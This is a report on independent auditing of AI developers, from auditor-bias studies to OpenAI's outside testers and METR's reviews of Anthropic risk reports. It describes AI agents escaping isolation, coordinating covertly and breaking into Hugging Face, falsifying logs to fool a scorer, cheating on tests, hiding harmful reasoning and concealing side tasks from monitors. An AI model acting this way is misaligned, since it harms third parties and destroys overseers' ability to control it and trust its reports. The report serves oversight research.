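The inequality describes an auditor who knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. Psychologists have found that working for someone can also change what a professional believes. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five difficult accounting cases. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. There was no real client and no fee at stake. The participants also had reason to be strict, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

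In a second experiment, members of the public acted as advisers to the buyer or the seller of a company. They then privately estimated its value for the experimenters and earned a bonus if they came close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers said $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Advisers on a fixed fee were biased too, and the type of pay made no significant difference. The advisers knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. This is a harsher test than most auditors face, since the advisers had just been helping one side in a negotiation.

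Forensic experts show a similar pattern. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher risk scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. Murrie told Pacific Standard in *Bias in the Court* that when the researchers later asked the experts who was most prone to this bias, "basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them."

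Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, because the same audit firms reported differently under different rules. A chimney reading leaves less room for self-deception than an accounting judgement does. Judging whether an AI model's risk is acceptably low leaves at least as much room as the accounting cases did, so a fixed fee from the company seems unlikely to be enough to prevent bias. OpenAI's assessors and the evaluators Anthropic has paid to work inside the company may all be trying to be fair and still be biased.

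The forensic experiment suggests a way to measure how much the client's identity affects an auditor's verdict. Two panels could review the same risk report, one working for the company and the other for an insurer that would have to pay for any harm. A consistent gap between their verdicts would give some idea of the size of the effect.

### Measuring AI risk a second time

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because an engineer could return to the same boiler, use the same procedure and compare the result with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. A second tester can check some claims about AI in much the same way, such as whether a filter still blocks a given set of requests or whether a log contains the entries an auditor described, as long as the company has kept the version the first auditor saw. But no instrument measures whether the overall risk is acceptable, and two honest auditors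 with the same evidence may disagree about it.

Repeating a test may not reveal that its score is misleading. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, an automated tool that looks for ways to cheat on tests of AI agents. On nine of ten such tests, including widely used ones for programming, simple tricks worked on nearly every task. A back-checker who ran the same test on an agent that had learned such a trick would get the same inflated score and conclude that the first auditor was accurate. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) lists several faults that its researchers encountered while checking AI tests, none of which could have been spotted from the reported numbers. To catch such faults, a back-checker needs the model's raw answers and the scoring software as well as the final score.

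Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same routine job. Far fewer organisations can test whether a frontier model helps with, say, biological weapons, and a lottery among two or three of them would not change much. Auditors also need time to learn how a company's systems work and to arrange secure access to them. Where auditors need time to learn about a client, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year, as might suit financial auditors who have to learn a client's books. The drawback is that auditor and client get to know each other better.

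Paying AI auditors from a central fund would still leave them dependent on the companies for access. As long as access is voluntary, a company can punish an unwelcome report by shutting the auditor out of its next model. For a research organisation whose reputation rests on testing unreleased models, that could hurt more than losing the fee. *L* in the inequality would stay high even if the company paid the auditor nothing. The fund would need to come with a right of access that the company cannot withdraw.

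AI companies also might not respond as the plants did. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator was able and willing to cut off their electricity. An accurate report about an AI model might still lead to a fix if customers or the press took notice, but the Gujarat result is not evidence that it would.

### Planted faults as back-checks

If nobody can measure the true risk, an overseer can still test an auditor by planting a fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that proposes this kind of test, in which the overseer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. They did not need to plant faults in Gujarat, because pollution varies by itself and the engineers could measure it. For AI, planting faults may be more practical than measuring the true risk.

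A government body, or whoever runs the central fund, could arrange for some audits to include a model with a hidden flaw, or a copy of the company's records with a fake alarming incident added. It would tell the auditor after the audit but before anyone acted on the false information. The company would have to help plant the fault and keep it secret, even from an auditor it liked.

The main difficulty is telling dishonesty from honest failure, since many capable auditors missed the faults in the experiments described earlier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a diligent auditor reports 60% of planted faults and a careless or dishonest one reports 20%. The bad auditor is then only twice as likely to miss any one fault (80% against 40%). Missing five in a row is 32 times as likely for the bad auditor, but at two planted faults a year, that test would take two and a half years. Taylor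 and colleagues likewise could not estimate a detection rate from their sandbagging game.

If a fault is so easy to spot that almost any tester who did the work would notice it, a miss suggests that the auditor skipped the work or kept quiet. Something similar went wrong in Gujarat, where some auditors apparently reported readings they had not taken. Hard faults are still useful for measuring skill, but it would be unfair to treat missing one as misconduct.

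Planted faults also have a weakness that Gujarat's back-checks did not. The engineers repeated real readings, so an auditor who lied about a real plant risked exposure. A planted fault tests only how the auditor handles planted faults. An auditor who can recognise them will report every one and go on hiding the real failures. The fake therefore has to be hard to tell from the real thing, which is a demanding standard when researchers still argue over how well their planted faults resemble natural ones. Overseers could combine the method with a review of the auditor's working files. (In the United States, a separate body already investigates the auditors of public companies.)

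### Paying for findings

A bounty raises *R* in the inequality and gives auditors a reason to search, but it also encourages them to look for whatever is quickest to find. At $5,000 per finding, an auditor could earn $100,000 in two weeks by collecting 20 slightly different prompts that get past the same filter. The same two weeks spent on a possible flaw in the company's internal monitoring might produce one finding or none. If auditors chose the prompts, the company would have a long list of small repairs to make, and its staff would have less time for serious problems.

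Paying more for severe findings, as software bug bounties commonly do, reduces the problem. But the auditor then gains from a high severity rating and the company, if it is paying, from a low one, so someone else has to set the rating. A bounty also pays nothing for correctly reporting that a system is sound, even though reaching that conclusion carefully may have taken just as much work.

Auditors in Gujarat earned the accuracy bonus when their readings matched the engineers', whether the plant was clean or dirty. Such a bonus is compatible with Brundage and colleagues' rule that pay should not depend on an audit's results, because auditors earned the same for a pass as for a failure.

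The nearest equivalent for AI would be to give auditors a mix of sound models and models with planted faults, pay them for telling the two apart, and deduct pay for false alarms. The British team in the sandbagging game would have done badly under this scheme, because in the first phase it wrongly flagged all three sound models it examined. A bounty paid only for finding faults would not have penalized those mistakes.

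## OpenAI's outside testers and investigators, 2025 and 2026

The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney again, but hardly anyone outside the largest AI companies could repeat the safety test that OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2025. OpenAI planned to publish the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. A company can put filters around a model on its own servers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can do neither once the weights are public, and people who want help with a weapon can retrain their copy until it stops refusing.

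### Reviewing the method for gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to find out how dangerous a retrained copy of gpt-oss could be. The researchers used "malicious fine-tuning", training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they used exercises in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. They wanted to know whether the retrained model would reach "High" capability, a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its written safety rules) that calls for stronger safeguards.

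OpenAI asked outsiders to review this method instead of repeating it, because the training required infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers were METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session with the researchers. SecureBio also ran its own tests on a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, and found it generally better at biology tasks than an ordinary version of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open model, but less reliable than OpenAI's o3.

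The draft reported results for o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, because the main experiments on gpt-oss were still to come. The reviewers could therefore influence those experiments, but they were not asked whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI required each recommendation to concern catastrophic risk, to improve the tests or add new ones, and to be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain (METR, 2025).

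METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several were about ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. Because o3 was already close to the High threshold, a flaw in ProtocolQA could have changed the verdict on whether the model had reached that threshold.

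OpenAI corrected the test, which had been overestimating performance, and reran every model on the new version. It added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the malicious training data. It also built a similar test from 52 procedures scientists had used in their own labs, so that the model could not have seen the answers online. In the paper, OpenAI specified what resources the imagined attacker had and separated wrong answers from refusals.

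OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from all reviewers, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent. It gave reasons for declining the other three urgent ones:

- One reviewer wanted every test to use "best-of-N" sampling, which takes the best of several attempts. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little more from repeating it on the rest.
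- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability, since it covers real laboratory trouble imperfectly. OpenAI thought that dropping it would leave a major gap.
- The last was to compare gpt-oss with closed models while scoring their refusals as zero, to see how much an open model adds when closed ones won't help. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the comparison would show little.

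These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent, the other reviewers made only five, yet six urgent ones would have to be theirs. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions. OpenAI also counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight.

The extra recommendation is probably METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI lists it as implemented, but METR considers it only partly addressed, because OpenAI first replied that it decides through "a holistic process" and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had pre-registered them.

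METR's discussion of the thresholds originally mentioned differences between the draft paper and the final one. OpenAI had METR remove the reference from its published account because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR disclosed the removal and wrote that its conclusions had not changed.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability even after malicious fine-tuning, and OpenAI released the models on August 5. The review had clearly improved the measurements, but an outsider who accepts all of them still cannot check the group's conclusion without knowing the threshold for High capability.

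### Terms for GPT-5's testers

Outsiders did directly test GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same month. OpenAI's list of testers included METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, several security firms, and government testers from Britain and the United States. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has compiled the terms of the testing, partly from companies' answers to a survey.

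The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind gave between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five for Grok 4, so OpenAI's limit was not an industry norm. But OpenAI allowed deeper access than Google, whose testers could switch off the filters but did not get a helpful-only model. Some of OpenAI's testers got one, and they worked with both early snapshots and final release candidates, though none had white-box access.

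OpenAI also let several organisations read the model's reasoning. METR received answers to an "assurance checklist" too. METR (2025) reported that these answers increased its confidence that its results were not misleading.

OpenAI could compensate testers with direct payment or free use of its models. METR accepts only free use. A tester who turns down the fee is still bound by the contract. The standard contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 define confidential information broadly enough to include the tester's own work and the terms of the contract. Before then, readers of an outside report could not easily find out what the testers had agreed to. A separate excerpt for researchers ends most confidentiality duties after two years, but not those covering trade secrets.

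OpenAI had the right to approve publications about work done before a model's release, but not about tests that outsiders ran independently on the released model. In its release documents, OpenAI summarised each tester's findings and let the tester check the facts, but made the final decisions about the text.

The timing of outside tests may matter most. The Future of Life Institute records that the outside tests of GPT-5 ended after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly among its staff. xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai reported finishing theirs before broad internal deployment. Testing just before public release protects the public from a dangerous product, but it comes too late to prevent harm from a model already running inside the company. A year after the GPT-5 tests, a model that OpenAI never intended to release caused the company's most serious known incident up to that point.

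### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each AI agent had to use a specified software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", data proving it had got in. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions, and hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

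After OpenAI disclosed its involvement, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, The Decoder reported. On July 29, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate this incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

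The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen that way would reveal little about agents that knew of the attack and stayed out of it. In their draft reports, the investigators noted the gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back with more. By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

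They checked OpenAI's claim that the larger set was nearly complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main week. Auditors of company records could routinely use this kind of modest check.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not get them into the program. While looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

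They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in, but they believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers. Some 700 took part. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was under way, over 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. (As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags at the start.)

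The most important finding for auditors is that some agents had learned to falsify parts of their logs, which an outside auditor would normally use to check a company's account of its models. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators had were interested in tampering with those records. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made the log show one command while they ran another. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not a person.

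### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI set the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 onwards. This excluded the agents' use of message boards during training, which began in May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant that observation was. The outsiders could not investigate why this early warning had stalled inside the company, because their scope began on June 26.

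The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of these, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The list left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Wijk and colleagues say at the start of their report that they did not examine the internal investigation or the planned fixes, but they disclose only further down that they did not examine the safeguards either. A reader who stops early could easily assume that they had.

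They also could not question the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI had quarantined it and told them that its own researchers had no access either. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data and often got it.

Some transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. Other agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents wrote over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch any of the analysis agents lying but could not rule it out. But three people could not have covered this material in six days without them.

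OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. According to a redaction statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals marked in the text. Those include details of how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. The private version had over a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased the rest.

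METR took no fee, although Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, they write that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they were conscious that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. They say this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. Refusing payment does not relieve this pressure, and although the footnote lets readers take it into account, they cannot tell which sentences it softened.

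### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI made many changes between August and November 2026. The main ones are below, with the reasons it gave.

| Announced or begun | Change | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release; largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that the coming Astra model might have critical hacking ability |
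| August 26 | Monitoring of reasoning in all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; clearer rules on who can stop a run | The same two |
| September 20 | Pause in training and testing the most capable models, until October 1 | An agent in training had reached the internet |
| September 28 | Guidelines calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues | The growing capability of its models |
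| November 18 | Publication of rules requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release | The Hugging Face incident |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced the first pause eight days before the outside report appeared. OpenAI had seen earlier drafts by then, so the investigators may have had some influence, but there is no public sign of it. Recommending fixes was outside their remit, so readers have no list of recommendations to compare with OpenAI's response, as they did for gpt-oss. The only change clearly traceable to the investigators is that OpenAI gave them more data.

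Paid advisers may have had more influence on the fixes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, with helping OpenAI identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. It also says that METR and Redwood's work informed OpenAI's analysis of the models' behaviour. But OpenAI's public summary of the incident does not attribute any particular change to an outsider.

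The September guidelines look closer to something METR had asked for. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has a section on investigating misalignment incidents, published two months after METR called for such investigations. That may be a coincidence, since most companies would have written something about investigations after an incident of this size.

The wider monitoring rests partly on OpenAI's own calculation that its newer system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the calculation in hindsight, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine certain subjects, including the effectiveness of safeguards. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes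 a separate three-week test in which researchers from METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps affecting production, but the testers have not verified this.

The September incident gives some evidence of how the new procedures worked. According to OpenAI's account, summarised by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an agent working on a training task found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Detection was much faster than in July, when agents had regained internet access 11 days before a security alert led OpenAI to them, and the improvement came from the company's own monitoring.

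Stopping the agent took longer, about two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had written that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This alert may not have counted as one of the most severe. An auditor with access to the incident log could check whether it did, and whether staff knew the rule.

OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out how the company now handles models from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞, training runs have no internet connection, and if a model reaches the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically. A central control can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop addresses September's delay better than the 35-second limit does, because that limit starts only once someone has given the order.

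Outsiders still test OpenAI's most capable models late in this sequence, before the third and last stage, public release. By then, OpenAI's staff may already be using the model for everyday work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack and its source code.

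## METR's reviews of company risk reports, October 2025 to May 2026

From August 2025, METR read Anthropic's written arguments that the risk from its models was low and judged whether the evidence supported them. By May 2026, it had reviewed three of these arguments and published its own assessment of four companies. This work differed from that of the outsiders at OpenAI, who tested models, advised on a method or investigated an incident.

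The reviews began with a trial run. Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when drafting began, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. It then examined nine ways sabotage might happen, such as the model poisoning its successors' training data.

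Anthropic's rules did not yet require such a report, because Opus 4 had not reached the capability level that triggers the requirement. The model was also already on sale, so a bad review would have been embarrassing but could not have delayed the release. It is therefore hard to tell from this exercise how either side would behave if a release were at stake.

### How METR checked Anthropic's answers

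On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft, and soon afterwards the internal critique. Anthropic and METR discussed both documents in a shared Slack channel, and Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

METR then wrote an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that its assessment would depend on. For each one, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain why. The assumptions included these:

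- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the dangerous skills under test.
- Nobody had seen the model play dumb in tests at any point in its training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic itself had seen.
- Training had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or scheming in its reasoning.

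A checklist like this is useful because a company can make a misleading argument without stating anything false, for example by not mentioning that an early version of the model underperformed on purpose. Once METR asks directly, the company has to confirm, decline or lie. The questions are public, but METR cannot publish the answers, so the public doesn't know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

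METR added two checks on the answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew of an error could object. After seeing the answers, METR also asked to interview employees who had not read them, to see whether their accounts matched the company's. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. The two checks conflict somewhat, because METR can't interview employees blind once they have read the answers.

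METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee is unlikely to know about everything from training methods to the behaviour of early snapshots, so the interview is weak evidence that the answers were right. The permission to contact staff privately may prove more valuable if METR gets to use it more.

METR also asked Anthropic for more detail in five areas. Anthropic provided evidence on its monitoring and on the deceptive persona in early snapshots. It said it had received no whistleblower reports of staff breaking its safety policy in matters related to sabotage. It explained how it had estimated the growth in computing power between models, but METR could not verify the estimates directly. The fifth question, about training pressure on the model's reasoning, led to the review's most important finding.

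### One finding from start to finish

Anthropic's tests and monitors relied partly on reading Opus 4's written reasoning. If training gives the model a lower score whenever its reasoning mentions something harmful, the model may learn to behave better, or it may learn to leave the harmful part out of the text. In the second case, reasoning that mentions nothing harmful is much less reassuring.

In its checklist response, Anthropic called this pressure negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

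In the published version, Anthropic acknowledges that its training probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It also admits to "internal miscommunications" about this, which became clear only when METR asked. Anthropic had apparently given METR a wrong answer because the people answering did not know what had happened in training, a mistake that an auditor concerned only with lying would have missed.

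After the correction, Anthropic still thought that a deceptive Opus 4 would have revealed its deception at some point, because it would have had to plan without writing anything down. METR replied that not mentioning a bad goal might take no planning, because it could be a habit the model learned in training, especially under the kind of pressure Anthropic had just acknowledged. METR rated this a significant issue, but thought real sabotage was still unlikely given how limited Opus 4 was.

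The finding also affected later models. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure, but moved away from using it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it credits METR with speeding up some of the changes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) also lists changes to training among the results of the exercise. METR's question thus helped to change how Anthropic trains its models, an effect that most outside reviews do not have.

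The fix did not prevent another failure. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was still refraining from training on the model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* then reported that Anthropic had accidentally exposed the reasoning of a later and more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to training pressure in about 8% of training episodes. ("CoT" means chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) Redwood counted this as at least the second independent incident. In its own risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

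Anthropic had changed its intended practice, but its processes did not ensure that the change took effect. Another checklist might not have caught the second failure, because staff who believed they were following the new practice would have confirmed that they were. Catching it would have required inspecting the training runs directly. A re-test for this kind of finding would therefore need deeper access than METR had in 2025.

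### Confidentiality and the right to veto

METR and Anthropic had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic read the October review before publication. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic was reading the review to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve its conclusions. Anthropic asked for no changes.

METR also influenced what Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic had redacted its reasons for ruling out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. METR thought readers should at least know what kind of evidence Anthropic had relied on, so Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in computing power. Readers still cannot check the estimate, but they know that METR has seen it.

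METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication of the March and May 2026 reviews. Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use because people would have asked why a review never appeared. Anthropic did not use the veto. Publication review led to only one change, in March, when METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR wants future agreements to limit the company's power to redactions.

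### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, went through a faster process. Anthropic shared it with METR on February 11, answered more than two dozen questions, received a draft review on February 25, and sent back a revised report on March 3. METR again saw the unredacted text and the internal critique, but METR's account doesn't mention a checklist or staff interviews.

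METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It doubted whether Anthropic's alignment tests had caught all of the model's bad behaviour, partly because of its own findings. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although the two sets of tests were not strictly comparable. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

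METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR doubted that the survey would reliably reveal an emerging dangerous skill.

Readers cannot follow some of the discussion because it was private. After hearing Anthropic's explanations, METR dropped three objections and marked them as resolved in its review. In one case, METR had wanted to know the model's score on a test that Anthropic considered unreliable. Anthropic told METR that the score was low and later added information to the report.

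Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6, when told to try, was much better than earlier models at hiding a harmful side task from a monitor. In another private answer, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

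Because METR had reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report, it also noticed that the 2026 report omitted a condition. Anthropic had made its 2025 conclusion conditional on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since a rival with weaker safeguards might give the model better opportunities for sabotage. METR asked Anthropic to restore the condition and repeated the request in its review of the revised 2026 report.

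A weakness in Anthropic's safeguards also persisted. In 2025, Anthropic described an AI monitor that ran on 10% of the code edits and commands its coding agent made for most employees. The company listed wider monitoring as a possible improvement and estimated that a monitor able to stop the model could reduce the risk more than tenfold. In March 2026, METR was still recommending that Anthropic increase coverage from 10% to nearly 100%.

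### The missing survey answer

The employee survey was also Anthropic's main evidence for its claim, in its broader risk report of February 2026, that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and development in AI or other key fields. The company concluded from this that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey more closely, because Anthropic had now shared the questions.

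The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have had to tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. Even if all 16 employees had ticked it, Anthropic could not have concluded from their answers that the risk was very low.

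The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see from the title that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the next level in its safety rules, and one heading mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But rechecking only the alarming answers tends to reduce their number, even if every conversation is fair.

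In its March review, METR wrongly wrote that all five had changed their answers. When METR asked again for the May review, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted that person as a no because it believed the employee "was clearly answering something different". The correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. The difference is small, but METR repeated the error even after reading the first report closely and asking over two dozen questions about it.

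METR's deeper objection to the argument was that AI need not automate research completely to be dangerous. If models did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic's survey asked about replacing a whole employee, so it was a poor way to detect this.

METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low, and that METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR still agreed with it because of its own test results and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating any key field since its release. In the March review, METR similarly acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

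That reasoning is sound for a model already on the market, but a company can't use it to decide whether to release a new one. By May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which neither the reasoning nor METR's review covered.

### Why fewer issues do not mean a safer model

In both March and May 2026, METR published two versions of its review. One covered Anthropic's text as METR had received it, and the other took account of revisions Anthropic had made or was expected to make. For October 2025, METR published only the final review, along with the number of issues in an earlier version. METR did not use its top grade, "critical", in any of these reviews. The March and May totals below are counts of the issues METR listed.

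| Review | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | 17 minor, 6 significant | 9 minor, 3 significant |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | 15 minor, 8 significant | 9 minor, 6 significant |
| Section on automated research, May 2026 | 4 minor, 5 significant | 3 minor, 4 significant |

In the first row, METR counted weaknesses in a document, so the drop does not mean the risk halved. After August 2025, Anthropic edited the pilot report mainly to describe the existing situation more clearly, not to add safeguards, and the model did not change.

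METR can withdraw an objection even though the behaviour behind it continues. In the February draft on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no case where the model seemed to be actively hiding what it was doing from a monitor that could read its reasoning. METR objected that the model's reasoning often included excuses for incomplete work, such as calling a problem "expected". METR removed the objection after Anthropic's revisions, but in its second review it still listed the same excuses as clearly misaligned behaviour.

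The totals are also a poor way to compare reviews. The May review has the fewest issues but the harshest verdict. A long report has more sentences to object to than a short section, and one serious flaw in the main evidence can matter more than a dozen unclear passages.

The grades can also mislead, because they depend on whether an issue threatens the report's conclusion. In May, METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have requested much more information, and might have graded some issues critical if Anthropic's response had not been reassuring enough. A company can therefore avoid the worst grade despite an inadequate argument if its conclusion looks true for other reasons. METR's tables do rate the company's reasoning separately from METR's agreement with the conclusion, and the reasoning rating is the better guide to how well the company understands its own risks.

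### The Frontier Risk Report

In spring 2026, METR also worked on its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, in which it made its own argument instead of responding to a company's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models as of February and March, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

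METR assessed the companies at one point in time, whether or not they were about to release anything, and plans to do so again. This approach suits the risks of internal use better than testing just before a public release.

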